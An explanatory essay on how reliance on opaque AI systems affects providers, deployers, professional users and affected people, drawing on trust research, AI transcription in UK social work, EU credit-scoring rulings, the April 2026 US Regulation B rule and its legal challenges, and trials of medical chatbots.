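# How the risks of relying on opaque AI differ for users, deployers and the people affected

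## Who relies on an AI system, and what each can see of it

People in lending, medicine, recruitment and public administration act on scores, alerts, summaries and advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of them cannot find out how a system reached its output, a problem researchers call opacity. The risks this creates depend on a person's role. A bank that buys a scoring model can lose money on a bad score, while an applicant can lose a loan, and the two have very different means of noticing that something went wrong.

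In Britain, for example, local councils buy AI transcription tools that record a social worker's conversation with a person in care and draft notes for the official file. CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, that put the number of local authorities using such tools at 85. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on rights to social care. In *Scribe and prejudice*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) thought the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. But CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in some official records.

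Four parties depend on such a sentence. The provider is the company that built or sells the tool, and is called the vendor when it sells to an organisation such as a council. The council is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The social worker is a professional user, who works with the output on the deployer's behalf. The person in care is an affected person, who bears the result without having chosen or operated the system. The sentence needs to be right so that the vendor can win its next contract, the council can meet its duties towards the person, the social worker can keep a file that will stand up to review, and the person can get suitable care.

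The people held responsible for an AI tool's output are not always the people who chose the tool. Social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools write, despite receiving little training or guidance, according to a summary in Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). In *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, Eichler (2026) reported that interviewees disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who should oversee them.

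The example lacks a fifth position, the individual user, who consults a system for personal purposes, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash. In practice she is both a user and an affected person, because she reads the advice and bears the result of following it. She differs from an affected person in the full sense only because she chose to ask. But the same patient may also have an appointment transcribed by a system she did not choose, since CARE reports that 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through a single platform, Accurx.

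### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the research on these relationships is framed as research on trust, a word with several meanings. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". People who trust expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Most later work borrows this definition. The paper is about people in organisations, but two of its points also apply to machines. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust arises only when something is at stake. Trust is also a willingness to take a risk, which is different from actually taking it.

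Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, borrowed from social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model, and reliance, which means acting on the system's output, is the behaviour. Reliance also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone who watches a social worker sign the tool's notes unread has therefore seen reliance, but cannot tell whether it came from trust or from a full caseload.

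People also rely on systems they say they do not trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either.

A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust. Everett and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness, because a system can look more or less reliable than it is. They argue that engineers may be able to make a product safe but cannot program trust into it, because people judge it for themselves from whatever cues they have. For an affected person who has never seen the system, those cues are likely to be the council's letterhead and the social worker's manner.

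Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI". On their view, as Everett and colleagues summarise it, genuine trust requires a trustee capable of goodwill or of responding to an obligation. Software is capable of neither, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but can trust only other people. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI systems as social agents, and cite preprint evidence that participants find it sensible to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The reply is reasonable as a description of how people think, but it doesn't refute the philosophical argument or establish whom people are trusting. Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (2025), consider it unclear whether people who judge an AI system's trustworthiness are judging the system, the company that developed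 it, or both.

### Over-trust, under-trust and calibration

Lee and See plot a person's trust in a system against the system's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Above the line, trust exceeds what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their automated navigation too much and did not step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Below the line, trust falls short of what the system can do, as it did among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

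Lee and See use two more terms to describe how precisely trust matches a system. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. When resolution is poor, people trust a much better or much worse system nearly the same amount. Specificity is how much trust attaches to particular parts of the system. A social worker shows high specificity when they accept the tool's record of names and dates but reread every line about a client's state of mind.

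Over-trust and under-trust matter most as patterns of reliance, because an attitude does harm only when someone acts on it. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less than that and losing benefits it could have provided. A common cause of over-trust is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself.

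*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies a stricter test to each piece of advice. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. Their reliance is appropriate when they can tell the two apart and act on the difference. Suppose that 95 of every 100 sentences in a tool's notes are correct. A social worker who signs everything may have a fair opinion of the tool and still put five false sentences in the file. A colleague who writes every note by hand keeps those five out but loses the time the other 95 would have saved. Knowing how accurate the tool is on average does not help either of them find the five. The two habits seldom do equal harm, and they seldom harm the same person.

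This evidence comes largely from novices. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices rather than people with expertise in the domain or in AI. The central measure is whether the user ended up with the right answer, and it doesn't cover how a wrong answer affects a third party. The wider literature on trust has a similar gap. Krueger and colleagues surveyed more than 34,000 research articles and found that almost 99% did not bring in the perspectives of outside stakeholders, among whom they count developers, policymakers and the general public.

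### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which draws on research on cockpits and control rooms, sorts how people deal with automation into four categories. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means that they rely on it too much, which leads them to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse means that they neglect or underuse it. The fourth category, abuse, covers the people who install a system.

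Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms. A designer who makes an alarm more sensitive reduces the number of real cases it misses but increases the number of false alarms. The right balance depends on how common the condition is, which designers often fail to consider. If a condition is present in 10 of every 1,000 cases, an alarm that catches nine of the ten but also goes off in a tenth of the other 990 will sound 108 times, and 99 of those will be false. An operator who learns that only one alarm in twelve is real has some reason to start ignoring them, and will then miss the nine real cases too.

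Abuse, the fourth heading, occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it will affect human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad habits may begin with a decision made by designers or managers. A council that gives its social workers a transcription tool without training or time to check the drafts would fit the description.

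The definition leaves out the affected person, however. It measures abuse by the effect on the performance of the operator, who in 1997 was typically a pilot or a plant worker. A system could suit its operators well, spare them effort and leave their skills intact, yet still harm the people whose files it fills, and none of the four headings covers that harm.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why outsiders cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The first is deliberate secrecy, which firms and institutions use to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since reading code and models is a specialist skill. The third is the way machine learning works. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit the data, and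 the result need not correspond to any reasoning a person could follow. Even in Burrell's simple examples, a network that recognises handwritten digits and a spam filter, an expert with full access to the weights does not find the kind of reasons a person would give. Burrell separated the three for a practical reason, which is that disclosure helps against secrecy but does little about the other two.

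Burrell's three forms of opacity affect providers, deployers and users differently. A provider has the code and the specialists, so its main obstacle is complexity, though it also faces secrecy if it built its product on another firm's model. A deployer usually runs into secrecy first. A council, for example, can ask for test results and design documents, but the vendor decides what to release beyond what the contract requires, and many councils have few staff who could understand the documents. Professional users face both of these limits and are also short of time. Individual users of a commercial chatbot face secrecy, complexity and their own lack of expertise, though they can ask the system a different question and compare the answers.

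The affected person may not even be told that the system exists. Someone who does not know that software drafted a note has no reason to ask how the software works.

But the ranking reverses when people check the output rather than the process behind it. The vendor's engineers can examine the transcription model, but they don't know what a client said in a kitchen in March. The social worker was there and may remember. The client knows better than anyone whether they spoke of suicide, and can see the error immediately if somebody shows them the page. Transcripts are easier to check in this way than most outputs. Nobody can check a score that predicts whether a borrower will default against memory, because it doesn't describe something anyone witnessed.

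### Fourteen interviews

*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies in which AI practitioners and people affected by AI were interviewed on the same subject. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners, each from a different company, and seven "decision subjects", their term for affected persons. The semi-structured interviews had eight guiding questions and lasted about 50 minutes on average. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently and grouped the codes into themes.

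The first theme was what trust requires. Both groups named positive expectations and risk, as the academic definitions do, and several interviewees added that the task must be too complex for a person to judge the answer. Practitioners also distinguished trust from compliance. One, who heads a small company whose system evaluates law cases, said that users may follow a recommendation because they "have no other solutions".

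The second was that trust in the system depended heavily on trust in other people, more than on the system's features. Practitioners talked about users' confidence in the team that built the tool. A decision subject who had encountered such a system in a job application talked about the people operating it, and thought they should at least disclose its use. Most of the decision subjects said a certificate would matter to them only if they trusted the body that issued it.

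The two groups differed on the third theme. Practitioners thought it important to be open about how they prepare data and build models, but no decision subject mentioned this in connection with trust. Practitioners also wanted the public to learn more about AI in general, while decision subjects doubted the value of this and wanted to know how the particular system had handled them. Both groups wanted more interaction with the system. Practitioners wanted to explore a recommendation, whereas one loan applicant wanted "to negotiate", and other decision subjects spoke of being treated as statistics or filtered out.

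A study of fourteen people can show that such a difference in outlook exists, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited participants through colleagues, friends, events and social media, in a project that began in 2021, before chatbots came into general use. Five of the seven decision subjects had been job applicants, and none had faced the tools that the interviewed practitioners made, so the two groups were describing different systems. The study had no separate group of professional users. Four of the decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering, which ought to make the sample unusually receptive to technical explanations. Some of them still found explanations too complex, or too slow to be of practical use, so it is less likely that better explanations alone would satisfy people with no such training.

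### Trust without a choice

These definitions fit the person in care less well. Discussing Mayer and colleagues' definition, Lee and See write that trust matters in a relationship only when people willingly put themselves at risk by delegating responsibility to another party. The council did the delegating for the person in care. Mayer and colleagues had already noted this difficulty in trust between people, since someone who lacks alternatives may cooperate, and so look trusting, without any trust. They also drew on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust involves choosing one course over others while aware that it may end in disappointment, whereas people with confidence never consider an alternative, as when most people leave home each morning without a weapon.

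By that standard, an affected person who knows about a system but cannot avoid it is complying. Someone who has never heard of the system is only exposed to it and does not have even confidence in it, though they may have confidence in the council.

However, if trust is an attitude that requires uncertainty and something to lose, as Lee and See hold, affected people can trust an AI system they did not choose. They can also sometimes avoid the system. Vereschak and colleagues point out that a patient who distrusts a doctor's AI-based recommendation may change doctors. They also cite research in which people subject to financial decisions over-trusted AI because they saw it as a higher authority.

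Affected people can trust an AI system, and some trust it too much, but their trust has little effect on the outcome. A social worker who becomes more sceptical of the tool will check more notes and let fewer errors through, whereas a person in care who becomes more sceptical changes nothing in the file unless somebody gives them a way to act on the doubt. Advice to calibrate trust is therefore for people who decide whether to rely on the system. When affected people are harmed, the cause is usually that someone else trusted the system too much or too little, so "exposure" describes their position more accurately than "trust".

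### Four questions

The same output can be convenient for one party and harmful to another. Four questions help establish each party's position in a given case: who chose the system, who can inspect it, who bears the consequences of an error, and who finds out that it happened.

The council chose the transcription tools, the vendor can inspect the model, and the social worker can inspect the notes. A false entry harms the person in care and, in a different way, the social worker who signed it. The hardest question is who would discover the error, and it matters because someone who never learns of an error can neither contest the decision nor find out what to change. The Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, and Eichler reports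 that assessments of the tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. A council won't find a false sentence by counting the hours saved. The sentence may come to light when a colleague acts on it, or when the person asks to see the file. If the tool has left something out, neither of them will have a sentence to query.

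## Credit: a phone contract refused on a score

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the courts call CK, was still trying to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles much of what people can demand from a company that has scored them automatically.

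Dun & Bradstreet was the provider, the operator was the deployer, and CK was the affected person. She had chosen the operator but not the scoring firm. The score was a prediction, so she could not check it against her memory.

### What the scoring firm told her

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The firm challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the score had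 come about, and that the firm had broken the law.

The ruling was final, but CK got no further information. The City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, turned down her request because it thought the firm had done enough, although the firm had added nothing since. CK took the refusal to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information from Dun & Bradstreet, including the score, showed her to have very good credit standing, whereas the actual profile had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court saw clear indications that the firm had told her something untrue.

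The mismatch was obvious only because the score the firm sent CK was favourable. If the firm had sent her a poor score with the same remark about equal weighting, the explanation would have fitted the refusal, and neither she nor the court would have had much reason to doubt it.

### When a score is itself the decision

The operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK, so a scoring firm can argue that it only supplies information and that any duty to explain a decision falls on its client. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, took this position in an earlier CJEU case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had turned OQ down after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the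 factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The judges held that a score itself counts as such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient, so the score largely determined the outcome.

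The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. She could not get one from the bank either, since a bank generally does not have the information. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which can provide the explanation.

It also limits the scoring itself. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Producing a score of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to reach a human being, give their own view and contest the result.

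How far the ruling reaches depends on what lenders do with scores. The judges relied on the referring court's description of that practice, according to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers. A bank could argue that the score does not determine the outcome if its staff weigh it against other evidence, but should not be able to if they nearly always follow it. An applicant would need the bank's refusal statistics to tell which of these its staff do.

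### What the firm has to explain

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what information CK should receive. The expert said Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose the personal data it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex. It would also have to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

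The CJEU set a different standard. CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to understand from it which of her data the firm used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not make sense of them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

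That kind of explanation is more useful for recourse than for contestation. If CK learns that a longer record of paid bills would have got her the contract, she knows what to work on. She can't change her date of birth, so learning that a different one would have got her the contract gives her nothing to work on, though it may give her grounds for a complaint. The explanation can also be accurate even if the model is bad. A firm could truthfully tell her that another address would have changed the result without knowing whether people at her address pay their bills any less reliably.

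The word "actually" also matters because of what had happened to CK. The judges said that if Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate profile of her for the operator, she could obtain it under her general right of access to her personal data. The firm would then have to explain why the result in that profile differed from the one it had sent her.

The judges ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. They also found an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret incompatible with the GDPR. Their solution helps with two of Burrell's three sources of opacity, because an authority or court can examine the secret information and appoint an expert to interpret it.

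However, it does so only for people who complain, and few would go to court over 10 euros a month. The ruling did not settle even CK's dispute. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, explains that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, but that too helps only people who know there is something to ask about.

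### What a wrong score costs each side

An example with invented figures shows how differently an error can affect a lender and an applicant. Suppose a lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when 100(1 − *p*) = 900*p*, so *p* = 10%. It lends when the risk is below 10% and refuses when it is above.

Suppose the applicant gains 500 from a loan she repays, perhaps because it pays for a car she needs for work, and loses 300 if she defaults. Adding her gains and losses to the lender's gives 600(1 − *p*) = 1,200*p*, which raises the break-even risk to 33%. The lender therefore refuses loans with a default risk between 10% and 33%, although they would leave the two of them better off taken together. It would do so even with a perfect score, because its cutoff doesn't include what the loan is worth to her.

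Errors in the score add to this. Suppose the score puts an applicant's risk at 12% when it is really 6%. The lender refuses a loan that would have earned it 40 on average (0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 900). The applicant misses out on a loan worth 452 to her on average (0.94 × 500 − 0.06 × 300), more than eleven times as much. If the score instead puts the risk at 8% when it is really 20%, the lender makes the loan and loses 100 on average.

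Ignoring a correct score does the same damage as following a wrong one. If the score correctly puts the risk at 6% but a loan officer distrusts it and refuses the contract, the lender loses the same 40 and the applicant loses the same 452.

| Score | True risk | What the lender does | Average result for the lender | Average result for the applicant | What the lender later sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
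| 12% | 6% | Follows the score and refuses (over-trust) | Forgoes 40 | Forgoes 452 | Nothing |
| 6% | 6% | Ignores the score and refuses (under-trust) | Forgoes 40 | Forgoes 452 | Nothing |
| 8% | 20% | Follows the score and lends (over-trust) | Loses 100 | Gains 340 | Defaults |
| 20% | 20% | Ignores the score and lends (under-trust) | Loses 100 | Gains 340 | Defaults |

The gain of 340 in the last two rows is an average. One borrower in five defaults and ends up 300 worse off, and a real default can leave her much worse off than that if it damages her credit record or she loses the car.

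This simplified example assumes that the lender charges everyone the same price, whereas real lenders often charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. It also assumes that the applicant has no other lender to go to. Adding the lender's and the applicant's amounts together treats a unit of money as mattering equally to both, which probably understates how much it matters to someone who is short of it. Different figures would change the ratio of 452 to 40, but a lender that considers only its own profit would still ignore the applicant's losses when setting its cutoff.

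### Why lenders do not see wrongful refusals

A lender learns whether a score was right by seeing who repays, and it can see this only for people it lent to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The label here is "repaid" or "defaulted", and only applicants the lender selected get one.

Suppose that 1,000 borrowers have a score of 8% and a true risk of 20%. The lender expects 80 defaults and gets 200. It loses 100,000 instead of making the 20,000 profit it expected, and somebody is likely to look into the model. Suppose instead that 1,000 applicants have a score of 12% and a true risk of 6%, and that the lender refuses them all. About 940 of them would have repaid. The lender has forgone 40,000 and the applicants 452,000, but neither amount appears in the lender's accounts.

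The applicants cannot supply the missing information. Each knows that the lender refused her and may be certain that she would have paid, but the 60 who would have defaulted may be just as certain. Retraining the model on the lender's own loans does not help much either, because those loans include nobody from the group it misjudged. For the same reason, a loan officer who wrongly overrides the score to refuse an applicant does not find out about the mistake.

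The lender could find out by making some loans it would normally refuse. If it lent to 500 applicants with a score of 12% and the score was right, it could expect 60 defaults and a loss of 10,000. If their true risk was 6%, it could expect 30 defaults and a profit of 20,000, and would know it could lend to others like them. But the lender would pay for the whole test, while most of the benefit would go to applicants. Credit records from other lenders are a cheaper substitute, though people who found a loan elsewhere may differ from those who did not.

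CK's operator had even less at stake. It risked losing a few months' payments on a 10-euro contract, and once it had refused her, it had no way of learning whether she would have paid.

### Who gains from a more accurate model

Lenders use machine learning to sort applicants more finely, which changes who gains and who loses even when the new model is right about every applicant. For example, an older score might give 100 applicants the same 12% risk, so the lender refuses them all. A new model correctly puts 60 of them at 6% and the other 40 at 21%. The 60 now get loans, which are worth 27,120 to them and 2,400 to the lender.

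The older score gives another 100 people a risk of 8%, and all of them get loans. The new model correctly separates them into 80 people with a risk of 5% and 20 with a risk of 20%. The lender refuses the 20 and raises its expected profit from 2,000 to 4,000, while the 20 lose loans worth 6,800 to them. Whether a person gains from the change depends on which side of the cutoff the old score put them and on how well the available data describe them. Good payers the lender knows little about may stay grouped with bad ones at 12%.

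These gains need not be shared equally between ethnic groups or between men and women. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), reports that as of 2023 American lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour at higher rates than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. The release also cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in 2 billion dollars more a year if they gave Black customers the same access to their products. The NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that the release announces. The figures are consistent with lenders passing over worthwhile loans, but the estimate is of revenue, so it doesn't account for defaults. The figures also don't compare lenders that use machine learning with lenders that don't, so they cannot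 show whether the technology has narrowed or widened the gap.

### Reasons in an American refusal letter

In the United States, an applicant like CK would have had a right to specific reasons from the lender that refused her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice containing either the specific reasons or a statement of their right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Consumer-report law, which also covers reports on job applicants, requires the lender to name the agency whose report it used.

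The reasons can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write only "length of residence", without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how much longer it needed to be. The CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which would give her more information.

Neither kind of explanation reveals a pattern across applicants. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people because of their length of residence, and most of them belong to one ethnic group. Every notice may be accurate, but no recipient will learn from it who else was refused for the same reason. Somebody has to compare refusal rates between groups to see the pattern.

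### The Regulation B rule of April 2026

American law has long had a form of liability, called disparate impact, that starts from such comparisons. A lender is liable for disparate treatment if it treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Under disparate impact, it can also be liable for a neutral policy that falls disproportionately on a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. This matters for opaque models because a claimant can show a difference in refusal rates without seeing inside the model or proving intent. Refusal rates can also be calculated without repayment data, so selective labels do not hide them. Selective labels can still make it harder to settle the next dispute, over whether the people refused really were a worse risk.

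In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a final rule removing disparate impact from the regulation. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but kept the duty to give reasons for a refusal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, gives 21 July 2026 as the date the rule took effect and considers it unclear whether the courts will agree with the bureau.

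The bureau's main reason was the wording of the statute. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, provided that this reading fits the law's purpose. The housing law refers to consequences in the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau found nothing in those words about effects. The regulators who first wrote disparate impact into Regulation B had relied only on congressional committee reports, which the bureau considered too weak a basis.

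The bureau also thought that disparate-impact liability could work against the act's purpose. Lenders worried about their statistics might start to consider race or sex when designing policies, or might drop innovations that would widen access to credit. Consumers would still be protected against deliberate discrimination. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies intended to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

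Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the bureau's proposal opposed it. Critics argued that "on the basis of" does refer to effects, because the Supreme Court had used the phrase that way in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, only a few years before Congress passed ECOA. They also noted that another section of the housing law, on mortgage lending, contains no language about effects either, yet the Supreme Court has held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau replied that the Court had used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*, and that the mortgage section includes an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA has no such exemption. This does distinguish the two statutes, but the courts will have to decide whether the distinction is enough.

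Critics also raised the practical objection that intent is hard to prove, and told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims are particularly important for automated credit models driven by AI. The CFPB answered policy objections in general by saying that "policy cannot override the law". One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to find any unnecessary policies that prevent them from doing so. In the worked example, the lender has that incentive, but it is worth 40 to the lender, while the loan is worth 452 to the applicant, and the lender must look for the mistake before it can respond to it.

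Despite the rule, lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages, and under some state laws. One commenter therefore expected banks to keep their compliance programmes much as they were. The rule matters more for car loans and other credit unrelated to housing, where an applicant may have only state law to rely on.

### The lawsuits

The first challenge came on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Two of the plaintiffs, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, are non-profit groups. The other two are companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. BLDS does statistical analysis for financial institutions, and SolasAI sells software that helps them find and reduce discrimination in their credit models. The National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026) reports that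 the plaintiffs accuse the bureau of exceeding its authority, allowing too little time for comment and failing to properly assess the rule's effects on consumers and small businesses. They want the court to vacate the rule, according to WTOP News' *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (2026).

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. According to Rouzer, Odette Williamson of the NCLC said credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms "in the age of AI-enhanced financial products".

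In September a lenders' group, the Mortgage Bankers Association, also sued, asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The bureau objects to the federal version on similar grounds. If both the bureau's rule and New Jersey's stand, an applicant refused a car loan by an opaque model could have a disparate-impact claim in one state and none in another.

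## Health advice: people who ask a chatbot about symptoms

Unlike CK, a user who asks a chatbot about a headache chose the system herself and can ignore its answer. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in June 2026 that 29% of patients used AI to find health information, up from 17% two years earlier, according to TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026).

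### A trial with 1,298 people

The most detailed evidence on how these conversations go comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised trial. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to written medical scenarios as if they were the patient at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

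The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three large language models (LLMs), the kind of system that runs a chatbot. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

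When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

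### Where the exchange broke down

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below the 94.9% the models achieved alone. In about half of the conversations where one came up, the user's final answer did not include it.

Much of the first loss came from what people left out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour. The chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had not described where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones.

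The models were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said the headache came on suddenly, a detail the first had no particular reason to think important.

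*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient volunteers and the tidy written cases developers use to test models. Doctors deal with this gap by asking questions. In an outpatient study the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

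The second loss may have occurred because people who dropped the right condition couldn't tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, rather than because they trusted it too little. Raees and Papangelis's test of appropriate reliance requires that ability. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

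Nobody in the trial was ill. Participants earned £2.25 and may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would, or thought more clearly. But developers cannot easily replace such trials with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to how well real people had done.

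### Tests of newer models

The models in the trial, which ended in October 2024, are now old. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises consumers on symptoms and on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It had to assign each case one of four levels of urgency, a task known as triage. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that needed none, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

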